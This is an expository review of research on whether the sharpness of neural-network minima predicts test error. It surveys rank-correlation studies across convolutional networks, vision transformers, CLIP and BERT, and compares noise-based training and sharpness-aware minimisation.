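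Dziugaite and Roy's bounds rose with network size. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues built a measure from single hidden units. For each unit, they multiplied how far its incoming weights had moved by the norm of its outgoing weights, then summed the products. Both factors shrank faster than 1/√h, where h is the number of hidden units, so the sum fell as the network widened. This measure behaved like the test error, and it does not use sharpness.

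### How much the experiments can support

Neyshabur and colleagues saw "no clear choice yet" among the measures, but wrote that "some combination of expected sharpness and norms" seemed to capture much of how networks generalise. They left open how the choice of optimiser keeps this kind of complexity low.

Their evidence is narrow even for this claim. It covers two kinds of network and a single setting of SGD. No network had a penalty on large weights, although such penalties are common in practice and affect both the norm and the sharpness of a solution. Width was the only ordinary training choice they varied. They drew their conclusions from the position of curves in a plot and did not calculate how often the measures ranked two networks correctly. Cheng and colleagues describe the study as "primarily qualitative".

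The conference reviewers raised some of these points before publication. In the published reviews, one called the analysis interesting but "inconclusive". Another asked for comparisons of architectures, SGD variants, and small and large batches. A third wanted the width experiment on CIFAR-10 as well. The authors replied that their measures worked poorly even for the simple change in architecture they had tried, and that they planned to study others.

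Jiang and colleagues, including Neyshabur as joint first author, later criticised this kind of design. They call the 2017 study small in scale and give two reasons why such experiments can mislead. Training on random labels changes the dataset artificially, so the results may not carry over to normal training. Varying a single setting, such as width, may change both the measure and the generalisation gap without any causal link between them.

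A made-up score, the number of random labels in the training set minus the number of hidden units, would pass all three experiments even though calculating it requires no trained weights. The score is higher for random labels than for true ones and increases linearly with the number of random labels. It also rises with the size of the confusion set and falls as networks widen, even beyond 128 units.

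## How well the measure predicts test error across many models

The 2017 experiments compared a few networks by eye. Later studies ranked dozens or thousands of networks by sharpness and by test error, then counted how often the two rankings agreed. Agreement depends heavily on which networks are compared. Expected sharpness predicts the test-error ranking better than chance for small convolutional classifiers that differ in ordinary training settings. For vision transformers and fine-tuned language models, it often does no better than chance or ranks them in reverse order.

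### Counting agreements

Kendall's τ compares every pair of models in a collection. A pair agrees if the sharper model also has the larger error, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

If four networks have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and generalisation gaps of 10%, 12%, 11% and 15%, the sharper network has the larger gap in every pair except the second and third. Five of the six pairs therefore agree, and Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ)/2, which is 83% here. A τ of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs agree, compared with 50% expected by chance.

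A positive τ over a mixed collection can hide complete failure inside it. Suppose three deep and three shallow networks have these values:

| Network | Sharpness | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deep 1 | 1 | 12% |
| Deep 2 | 2 | 11% |
| Deep 3 | 3 | 10% |
| Shallow 1 | 4 | 22% |
| Shallow 2 | 5 | 21% |
| Shallow 3 | 6 | 20% |

The measure correctly orders all nine pairs of a deep and a shallow network by generalization gap, but it reverses the order in all six pairs of equal depth. Overall τ is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2, even though τ is −1 at each depth. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Picking the flattest network would give a gap of 12%, although another network has a gap of 10%.

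### Thousands of small convolutional networks

To address this problem, Jiang and colleagues (2019) varied seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They trained networks with all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10 to a cross-entropy of about 0.01. They repeated this five times, and once on SVHN, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

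To see whether a measure responds to one setting, they held the other six fixed. For learning rate, this gives 729 groups of three networks that differ only in learning rate. They averaged τ over the groups for each setting, and their summary score, Ψ, is the mean of the seven averages. A hypothetical measure that ranked networks by depth and ordered those of equal depth at random would reach an overall τ of 0.362 on this collection but a Ψ of only 0.11.

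The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the fixed-tolerance version of sharpness, which is based on the largest noise or weight change that leaves the training error at 10%. The second column shows how well the setting alone ranks the networks, using rules of thumb such as "more dropout, smaller gap".

| Setting varied | Rule of thumb | Average, uniform noise | Average, magnitude-scaled | Worst case, uniform | Worst case, magnitude-scaled |
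|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.22 | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| All networks, τ | – | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
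| Ψ | – | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

This study concludes that sharpness-based measures performed best overall, and people often cite it as evidence that sharpness predicts generalisation. But its strongest result is for worst-case sharpness with magnitude scaling. The two average-case measures, which correspond to expected sharpness, are clearly weaker. They also fail on dropout, where the true pattern is almost perfectly regular. Where they succeed, they may add little. For learning rate, expected sharpness under uniform noise has a τ of 0.74, and sorting the networks by learning rate gives 0.73.

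Measures that involve no noise did about as well. The path norm had a τ of 0.37 and a Ψ of 0.31, and the variance of the gradients at the end of training had 0.31 and 0.29. To gauge how hard the task is, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gap plus random error. This ranking scored 0.44 on τ and 0.26 on Ψ with an error of five percentage points, and 0.71 and 0.49 with an error of two points. Expected sharpness under uniform noise scored below the five-point ranking on τ and between the two rankings on Ψ.

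A further test measured how well sharpness predicts which of two networks has the larger generalization gap when some of their settings are already known. Expected sharpness under uniform noise removed about 3% of the uncertainty for the pair of known settings where it helped least. The best worst-case measure removed about 5%.

The SVHN networks show why Ψ is needed. On these networks, the magnitude-scaled average and worst case had the same overall τ (0.57), but Ψ was 0.34 for the average and 0.52 for the worst case. Both measures followed depth almost perfectly (0.98), and depth dominated the overall ranking.

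The stopping rule also matters, because even the small differences in training loss that remained among the networks ranked their generalization gaps with a τ of 0.15.

### The worst setting instead of the average one

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages over settings still hide failures. A measure that explains generalisation should work in every setting, so they proposed judging each measure by its worst performance in any setting, a standard statisticians call distributional robustness.

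For example, an average rank correlation of 0.5 over 729 groups could mean that the measure ranks models moderately well in every group, or that it ranks them perfectly in three quarters of the groups and in exactly reverse order in the rest. The second case would be a serious defect for anyone whose models fall in the reversed groups.

Expected sharpness does poorly by this standard even at the level of whole settings. Its weakest setting in the table is dropout, where it scores −0.03 under uniform noise and −0.22 under magnitude-scaled noise. Of the four measures, only magnitude-scaled worst-case sharpness is positive in all seven rows. Its lowest value, 0.15, means it orders about 57% of pairs correctly.

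### When the optimiser changes

*Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) reports a simpler kind of failure. The study mainly used the worst-case sharpness of Keskar and colleagues, so its results bear only indirectly on expected sharpness. The researchers trained a small fully connected network and a ResNet-50 on two-class tasks, digits 0–4 against 5–9 from MNIST and cars against cats from CIFAR-10. To obtain a range of test errors, they added mislabelled images to the training set, as in the 2017 confusion-set experiment.

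With plain SGD, flatter networks did better on new images, though with a lot of scatter. With Adam, this relationship broke down for the small network. It also broke down with Entropy-SGD, a variant of SGD that explicitly rewards flatness. Neither optimiser changed test performance much, so flatness can change greatly with the optimiser even when generalisation does not. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, switching to Adam weakened the relationship less.

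Another quantity closely predicted generalisation across optimisers. Zhang and colleagues estimated the probability that a network with random weights would compute the same function as the trained one, meaning that it would give the same answers on the training and test images. Functions with a higher probability generalised better. The probability depends only on the function, so rescaling the weights without changing the function does not affect it. Estimating it requires the network's predictions on the test images, though not their true labels, so it cannot directly replace a measure computed from only the weights and training data.

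In one experiment, a network kept training for 1,000 epochs after it had fitted its training set. Its sharpness kept falling because the cross-entropy loss kept falling, but the labels it predicted no longer changed. Comparing two networks that stopped training at different times can therefore confuse flatness with training time.

### Vision transformers and fine-tuned models

Until 2023, most of the evidence came from convolutional networks on small images. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* extended it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and to models that people actually use. It examined four collections:

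- 56 vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, trained from scratch on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They differed in augmentation, weight decay, dropout and learning rate, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- 54 models with the same settings, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One was the base model and the others came from fine-tuning it on ImageNet with random settings.
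- 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset). These differed only in their random seed.

The researchers measured sharpness on 2,048 training images or texts in batches of 256, averaging over 100 noise draws per batch. They added larger noise to larger weights. They made every measurement at three noise scales, with and without logit normalisation, which removes the effect of confident outputs. The table gives the Kendall correlation between sharpness and ordinary test error, from the smallest noise scale to the largest.

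| Models | Outputs | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet from scratch | Normalised | 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.09, 0.08, −0.11 |
| | Ordinary | −0.55, −0.44, 0.13 | −0.42, −0.42, −0.34 |
| Pre-trained on larger ImageNet | Normalised | −0.11, −0.12, −0.25 | −0.49, −0.48, −0.45 |
| | Ordinary | −0.02, −0.07, −0.11 | −0.13, −0.10, −0.10 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Normalised | −0.03, −0.21, −0.19 | −0.04, 0.04, −0.08 |
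| | Ordinary | 0.13, 0.06, 0.19 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Normalised | −0.35, −0.37, 0.01 | 0.04, −0.09, 0.05 |
| | Ordinary | −0.34, −0.34, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.04, −0.11 |

With 56 unrelated models, chance alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.09, so values within 0.2 of zero mean little. Most values in the table are in that range or below it.

The top row is an exception that the researchers acknowledge only in the appendix, as the one case where low sharpness goes with low test error. In the main text they state that none of the settings supports a link between flatness and generalisation, but they base this mostly on worst-case sharpness. For the transformers trained from scratch, expected sharpness with normalised outputs has a τ of about 0.45 at every noise scale, so it orders about 72% of pairs correctly. The same measure fails on the same architecture after pre-training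 on the larger dataset, and without normalisation the correlation reverses. The result is real, but nobody could have known in advance that this version of the measure would work for this collection of models.

Judging by the label on the average-case figures, the noise for these large models seems to have been uniform within a range proportional to each weight, not Gaussian. The two kinds of noise gave almost identical correlations on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, so the difference is unlikely to matter.

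Larger models are seldom trained to zero training error, which might explain why the measure fails to predict their test error. To check, the researchers trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. For the transformers, every correlation between average-case sharpness and test error was negative, from −0.08 to −0.45, under both uniform and magnitude-scaled noise, with and without normalisation. For the ResNets, the correlations were weakly positive under uniform noise and ranged from −0.31 to −0.50 under magnitude-scaled noise without normalisation.

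### What sharpness was tracking

Among the ResNets, the worst-case measure ranked networks by test error accurately within subgroups trained with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup (a method that trains on blends of two images), but poorly across subgroups. Networks within a subgroup differed mainly in learning rate, and sharpness fell as the learning rate rose.

This suggests that the learning rate could explain the whole pattern. A large learning rate makes training end at a flatter point. When it also lowers test error, as it does for ResNets trained from scratch, sharpness looks like a good predictor. Batch size, momentum and weight decay change the amount of noise in SGD much as the learning rate does, so Jiang and colleagues, who varied all of them, may have observed the same trend several times.

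The correlation between expected sharpness and error changed sign among fine-tuned CLIP models, where flatter models did worse on images unlike the training data. CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied collection than ImageNet, and its features work well on unusual images. Fine-tuning at a large learning rate damages those features, and it also produced flatter models. With ordinary outputs and the smallest noise scale, the correlation (τ) was −0.62 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, and −0.67 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. A τ of −0.67 means that the flatter model had the higher error in more than four out of five pairs. The correlation weakened at larger noise scales, and with normalised outputs it became positive at the largest one (0.26 and 0.23).

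The BERT models showed the same pattern. They performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error ranged from about 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as matching words fail. The correlation between expected sharpness and that error ranged from −0.16 to −0.58. The models differed only in random seed, so the learning rate cannot explain this correlation, and the study gives no other explanation.

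### A case where the right measure is known

In the same paper's diagonal linear networks, where β_i = u_i v_i, the average and the worst case favour different solutions, as described earlier. The type of noise makes a further difference. At a perfect fit with standardised inputs, magnitude-scaled noise gives an expected sharpness proportional to

Σ_i β_i²

If the noise variance on each weight is instead proportional to its own size divided by its partner's, the result is proportional to

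Σ_i |β_i|

Both measures are unchanged when u_i is rescaled against v_i, but they can disagree about which solution is flatter. Of the two solutions compared earlier, the one with a single coefficient of 3 has the smaller sum of absolute values (3, against 5 for the one with ten coefficients of 0.5) but the larger sum of squares (9 against 2.5). So when only a few inputs matter, sharpness under the usual magnitude-scaled noise is lower for the wrong solution.

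In the paper's experiment on a problem of this kind, the better-matched measure predicted test loss with a τ of about 0.8. That is high, but the researchers chose the measure knowing what the true solution looked like. For photographs or text, nobody knows what the true solution looks like, and a measure's invariance to rescaling does not reveal it.

### Regularised networks that end sharper

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared training methods rather than ranking a large collection of models. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformers under six conditions, using the same ten starting points and data orders for each. The conditions combined weight decay, augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to lower worst-case sharpness.

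One of their measures is close to expected sharpness. They move the weights to 100 random points at a small fixed distance, average the absolute change in training loss and divide by a constant. Another is Petzka and colleagues' relative flatness, for which a higher value also means a sharper minimum. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The training accuracies are calculated from the reported gaps.

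| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Loss change under random moves | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 100% | 0.000014 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.000034 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.000058 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.000087 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 0.19 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 0.13 | 4,971 |

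The flattest of these networks has the lowest test accuracy, and the most accurate one is more than 9,000 times as sharp, measured by expected sharpness. Choosing the flattest network would give a test accuracy almost 19 points below the best.

Mason-Williams and colleagues read this as a sign that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. In a small supporting experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points. Sharpness rose as they moved the rings closer together, leaving less room for the boundary, but every network still classified all new points correctly. A sharp minimum can therefore come from a problem that needs a tight boundary, not only from memorising.

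The large differences in the table also have two other explanations. The networks trained with augmentation had not completely fitted the training images, and unfinished training raises the random-move score. This happens because the measure takes absolute changes, so the slope of the loss does not cancel as it does in expected sharpness. The effect must have been large on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with smaller images than ImageNet. There, augmentation alone gave a score about 5,000 times that of plain training, and the results imply training accuracies of 71% with augmentation and 100% without it.

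The second explanation is that the networks differ in confidence. The plain network's predicted probabilities were off by 18.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for the best network. An overconfident network has a low training loss with little curvature, however well or badly it predicts new data. This may be why the first four rows differ, even though they all have full training accuracy.

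Greater sharpness does not always improve test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone raised relative flatness from 32 to 137 (higher values mean sharper minima), and test accuracy fell from 53.0% to 52.1%. In the same study, flatter networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps when trained without regularisation, but there was no such tendency among networks trained with augmentation and SAM.

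### Fragile measures

Zhang and Louis say a good measure should barely change when a small change in training barely affects a network's performance. They call measures that fail this condition fragile, and they tested many measures by changing only the optimiser or the learning rate.

The path norm changed the most. For a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, switching from SGD to Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 lowered it from about 100,000 to about 0.1 on the smallest training sets. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought it back to 100,000 or more. Test error was similar throughout.

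The PAC-Bayes measures are steadier. The main one they examined is

√( ‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10 ) / √n

where n is the number of training examples here, and σ is the largest noise the network tolerates. Its overall size changed little between optimisers. But after the network had fitted the training set, it kept growing under Adam and stayed level under SGD with momentum. Zhang and Louis also scored each measure by how far it varied between runs with nearly the same test error, after subtracting the variation due to random seeds. PAC-Bayes measures scored as highly unstable. Counting the parameters scored close to zero, but only because a count ignores training entirely, so stability alone is not enough.

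As noted in the section on the PAC-Bayes bound, this measure also gives nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula partly explains this. If the ratio of weight norm to tolerable noise stayed fixed, going from 100 to 50,000 training examples would divide the measure by about 22 on any dataset, whereas test error falls much faster on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The result therefore depends on the weight norm and sample size as well as the noise tolerance, and expected sharpness alone might behave differently.

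The finding on wrong labels is harder to reconcile with the earlier evidence. Measures of this type were typically insensitive to the share of corrupted labels in the training set, whereas in 2017 Neyshabur and colleagues found a clear separation between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random ones. Both results can be correct, since the 2017 plots showed sharpness and norm separately and used a different network. But a test gives a measure only weak support if the measure passes it in one set-up and fails it in another.

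### Replies in defence of flatness

Defenders of flatness argue that many of these comparisons are unfair because changing the depth or the data changes the loss surface, and there is no reason to expect curvature on different surfaces to be comparable. This objection weakens part of the case against the measure, including its failure to separate MNIST from CIFAR-10. But it also weakens some of the supporting evidence, since depth was one of the settings on which sharpness did best in the 2019 study, and the random-label experiments changed the data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* used one architecture and one training set within each collection, measured sharpness on the same unaugmented examples, and still found mostly weak or negative correlations.

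Normalisation is the other common remedy. Zhang and Louis report that even careful versions of the measures behaved differently after mild changes in training, contrary to the view that the fragility comes from naive versions. In the transformer results, normalising changed the correlation from −0.55 to 0.46 on one collection of models and made no useful difference on another.

*Flatness After All?* (2025) goes further and changes what counts as flat. It proposes the soft rank of the Hessian,

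Σ_i λ_i / (λ_i + c)

where λ_i are the eigenvalues and c is a small constant. This roughly counts the directions with noticeable curvature and ignores how steep each one is. With c = 0.01, minimum A from the earlier examples (a single eigenvalue of 100) scores 1, and minimum B (1,000 eigenvalues of 0.2) scores about 950. The justification comes from classical statistics, where the expected gap between test and training loss is about the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of examples. It needs the network's probabilities to be well calibrated, that is, to match how often its answers are right. Overconfident networks, the ones that distort ordinary sharpness most, are also where this argument is on its weakest ground.

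A more modest defence is that flatness may be sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary, since many sharp minima may also generalise well. Low values of τ would not refute this claim, so the right test is whether the flattest models in a collection are among the best. The transformer study checked this and found no consistent support. Among its CLIP models, the flattest tended to do worse on unfamiliar images. The flattest ResNet-18 in the table above is the least accurate of the six, although confidence and unfinished training complicate that comparison. Nakai and colleagues also treat sharpness as a practical tool for choosing a model, when the test inputs come from a different distribution.

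### Forecasting the result of fine-tuning

A measure can help predict performance without explaining it. *TuneAhead*, the fine-tuning forecaster described earlier, uses its flatness score this way. The score comes from a short trial run, so it describes the start of training rather than the endpoint.

The forecast also uses 23 other features, so its accuracy cannot be attributed to flatness alone. The score's contribution is the accuracy lost when it is removed and the predictor is refitted on the other 23. That loss can be small even if the score correlates well with the final result, because the training loss and its slope after 100 steps may already carry the same information. It can also be large in a collection where the learning rate varies widely, because the score may then stand in for the learning rate, as it did for the CLIP models. Ruling this out would require a test on runs that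 share a learning rate.

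## Whether training that lowers the measure improves test error

A correlation between sharpness and test error can come from a third factor, such as a learning rate that changes both. Researchers can rule this out by training the same network on the same data with and without a penalty on sharpness. If the run with the penalty has a lower test error, the penalty caused the improvement.

A sharpness penalty can also shrink the weights or stop the network from fitting every training example. Either can lower test error by itself, so an improvement doesn't show that flatness was the cause. The evidence for flatness is stronger if the penalty reduces sharpness as intended and test error improves more when sharpness falls further.

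### Training on noisy weights

The most direct way to lower expected sharpness is to minimise the average loss of noisy copies of the network. By definition,

E[L̂(w + ν)] = L̂(w) + expected sharpness

so this minimises the sum of the training loss and the expected sharpness, whatever the noise scale σ. For small noise the second term is (σ²/2) tr(H), so a larger σ penalises curvature more heavily. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked this formula on fine-tuned networks with 100 noise draws and found it accurate to within 3%.

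One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector ν from N(0, σ²I).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch at the noisy weights w + ν.
3. Remove the noise and apply that gradient to the clean weights: w ← w − η ∇L̂_B(w + ν).

Each step uses a new batch and new noise. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Bruno, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) explains that one noise draw per step is enough because the gradient at the noisy weights is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the noise-averaged loss. Each step therefore needs one gradient, as in ordinary SGD.

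In the two-weight example with loss ½(ab − 1)², the noise-averaged loss is exactly

½(ab − 1)² + (σ²/2)(a² + b²) + σ⁴/2

The middle term is an L2 penalty on the weights. At σ = 0.1 the minimum is at a = b = 0.995, where the network is flatter but slightly less accurate (ab = 0.99). At σ = 1 the minimum is at a = b = 0, where the output does not depend on the input. Training this network with noise is the same as training it with a weight penalty, so we cannot distinguish a benefit of flatness from a benefit of small weights.

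Zhang and colleagues analyse a larger problem of this kind, recovering a hidden low-rank matrix from random measurements. Among solutions that fit the measurements, the Hessian trace is roughly proportional to the sum of the recovered matrix's singular values. The true matrix has the smallest such sum, so the flattest solution is the correct one. In a simulation with a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5, plain gradient descent and noise training both fitted the measurements, but only noise training did well on new ones.

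### Cancelling the first-order noise

Expanding the gradient at the noisy weights shows how the method works and why it can fail:

∇L̂(w + ν) ≈ ∇L̂(w) + Hν + (a term with third derivatives)

Training with Gaussian weight noise ν of variance σ² uses the gradient at w + ν, which is approximately ∇L̂(w) + Hν + ½∇(νᵀHν), where H is the Hessian of the training loss L̂ at w. Averaged over the noise, the second term is zero and the third is (σ²/2)∇tr(H), the gradient of the curvature penalty. At a perfect fit ∇L̂(w) is zero, so the average step moves the weights towards a lower trace. The step can take the weights off the set of solutions, but the ordinary gradient then pulls them back, so over many steps they drift along the set to flatter solutions. Ahn and colleagues use the average of the third term to prove that an algorithm can reach minima with a small Hessian trace using only gradients.

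On a single draw, however, Hν is far larger than the slope of the penalty. At a = b = 1 with σ = 0.01, the gradient for a averages 0.0001, but its standard deviation across draws is 0.014, about 140 times as large.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use each noise vector in both directions, in a method they call noise stability optimisation (NSO):

w ← w − (η/2) [ ∇L̂_B(w + ν) + ∇L̂_B(w − ν) ]

The two Hν terms have opposite signs and cancel, while the curvature term is the same on both sides and remains. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.014 to 0.00024, only 2.4 times the average gradient. Each step now needs two gradients, but computing them at two independent draws would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.010.

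In their experiments, the two-sided version had 3.6% higher test accuracy on average than two independent draws, and a Hessian trace 10.6% lower.

### When noisy gradients help

Results from variational learning point the other way. Variational learning trains a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. If the distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, this amounts to training on the noise-averaged loss. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, analysed gradient descent that averages the gradient over N noise draws per step. For a loss with a single weight, curvature λ and distance m from the minimum, one can work out that the average loss falls in the next step only if

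λ < (2/η) × m² / (m² + σ²/N)

Without noise, the limit on curvature is the familiar 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1. When m and σ are both 0.1, the limit is 10 with one noise draw per step and 16 with four. Noisier gradients therefore push training out of sharp regions where plain gradient descent would be stable.

Ghosh and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks on CIFAR-10. The largest Hessian eigenvalue stayed near the predicted limit, and it ended lower when σ was larger or when each step used fewer noise samples. A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all ended with a lower largest eigenvalue and higher test accuracy than under full-batch gradient descent without weight noise. That baseline also lacks the noise of SGD, so the comparison does not show an advantage over ordinary training.

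This is consistent with the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which uniform noise added to the gradient failed to move a network out of a sharp endpoint. Noise added to the weights reaches the gradient as Hν, which is largest along steep directions, and noise along those directions did move their network out.

Whether it helps to cancel Hν may depend on whether training starts from scratch or from a pretrained model. Ghosh and colleagues trained from scratch with full batches and measured the top eigenvalue, while Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with small batches and measured the trace. Zhang and colleagues got 1.2% higher test accuracy when they averaged over two pairs of noise draws instead of one.

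### Sharpness-aware minimisation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the main alternative to training with random noise. SAM minimises the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus an L2 penalty. It is motivated by a bound on test loss that has the same structure as the PAC-Bayes bound. The SAM bound is the worst nearby training loss plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

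SAM approximates the worst nearby point with one uphill step:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there, on the same batch, and apply it to the original weights w.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes two gradients per step, one after the other, so Foret and colleagues allowed SGD twice as many passes through the data and reported its best score. With basic augmentation, a Wide ResNet had 2.7% test error on CIFAR-10 with SAM and 3.5% with SGD. On CIFAR-100 it had 16.5% with SAM and 18.8% with SGD. SAM also lowered the CIFAR-100 error of a larger network, PyramidNet, from 19.7% to 14.6%. These gains are well outside the 95% confidence intervals over five runs, and they are the clearest evidence that a method designed around sharpness can lower test error.

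The SAM results are less clear as evidence about sharpness itself. The SAM update omits some second-order terms from the gradient of the worst-case loss. In an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues included these terms, which made the method match its objective more closely, but performance got worse.

### Random noise against SGD and SAM

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 on six image datasets. SAM and NSO each used two gradients per step, and SGD used one. The table gives test accuracy, with the Hessian trace in brackets.

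| Dataset | SGD | SAM | NSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% (4,128) | 97.0% (2,429) | 97.6% (1,728) |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8% (13,188) | 84.0% (9,227) | 84.9% (5,244) |
| Aircraft | 60.5% (5,471) | 62.3% (4,499) | 63.2% (3,678) |
| Indoor scenes | 76.7% (3,629) | 77.2% (3,159) | 78.2% (2,737) |
| Retina scans | 62.2% (28,607) | 65.0% (15,444) | 67.0% (10,970) |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0% (3,674) | 77.0% (3,285) | 78.1% (2,958) |

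On the first five datasets, the method with the lower trace always has the higher accuracy. By the small-noise formula, the expected sharpness on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.01 would be 0.21 for SGD, 0.12 for SAM and 0.09 for NSO. The retina test set has only 250 images, so the gap between SAM and NSO there is five images.

Noise training with one draw per step helped little in this setting. In a separate comparison, it improved on SGD by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the aircraft, indoor and retina datasets, about the size of the variation between runs. NSO improved on SGD by 1.4 to 4.9 points. It also fit the training data less closely, with 95.8% training accuracy on the aircraft images against 100% for SGD, so part of its gain may come from weaker fitting rather than flatness. NSO's advantage over SAM and similar methods remained when none of the methods used weight decay or momentum, so weight decay does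 not explain it.

The gains were larger on language tasks. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the question set Commonsense QA, SGD reached 27.7% test accuracy with a trace of 372, SAM reached 32.7% with a trace of 288, and NSO reached 39.2% with a trace of 208.

**Training from scratch.** Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, trained image classifiers from scratch with Gaussian noise scaled to the norm of each filter (a group of weights in a convolutional layer). They also tested two improvements. The adaptive version puts less noise on filters that have had large gradients. The mixed version averages the noisy loss with the clean one:

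½ E[L̂(w + ν)] + ½ L̂(w) = L̂(w) + ½ × expected sharpness

Halving the penalty allowed noise 1.5 times as large in the CIFAR experiments. The mixed version needs two gradients, which can be computed in parallel because neither depends on the other. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Gradients per step | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
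| SGD | 1 | 96.10% | 78.10% | 76.62% |
| Noise | 1 | 96.01% | 80.21% | 76.77% |
| Adaptive noise | 1 | 96.30% | 80.71% | 77.02% |
| SAM | 2 | 96.56% | 80.48% | 77.15% |
| Mixed noise | 2 | 96.58% | 81.18% | 77.82% |
| Mixed adaptive noise | 2 | 96.68% | 81.38% | 78.04% |

Simple noise helped on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on ImageNet with this network. On CIFAR-10 it made no real difference for any of the four architectures tested. Adaptive noise came close to SAM with half the computation. With two gradients per step, mixed adaptive noise beat SAM on ImageNet by 0.8 to 1.1 points for all four architectures. On CIFAR, however, a Wide ResNet did slightly better with SAM.

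**Noisy labels.** Bruno and colleagues combined weight noise with Langevin dynamics, which adds further random noise to each update so that training explores more of the landscape. A formula links the two noise levels, leaving one of them to tune. They tested this method, fSGLD, on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the two datasets with noisy labels. A ResNet-34 reached the following test accuracies:

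| Method | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.31% | 58.47% | 22.0 |
| SAM | 91.53% | 59.18% | 41.3 |
| fSGLD | 91.37% | 61.51% | 23.7 |

On CIFAR-10N, fSGLD also ended with a lower Hessian trace and top eigenvalue than either SGD or Langevin dynamics without weight noise. When Bruno and colleagues fixed the Langevin noise and varied only the weight noise, accuracy was highest at intermediate values of σ. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with SGD that the weight noise improved accuracy.

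The simplest form of noise training does worse than SAM but takes half the computation. The improved one-gradient methods roughly match SAM, and the two-gradient noise methods usually beat it. However, each of these improved methods has its best results in the paper that proposed it. Foret and colleagues gave SGD a doubled training budget, but Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did not, so the gains these two groups report over SGD are less certain than their gains over SAM.

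### Why simple noise lags behind SAM

One explanation is that random noise must be much longer than SAM's uphill step to raise the loss by the same amount. Li and colleagues found that it had to be about 100 times as long for a trained ResNet-18. Noise that long stops a run from converging. Their bound on the average squared gradient contains a term that is proportional to σ²n, the squared length of the noise vector, and does not shrink with longer training.

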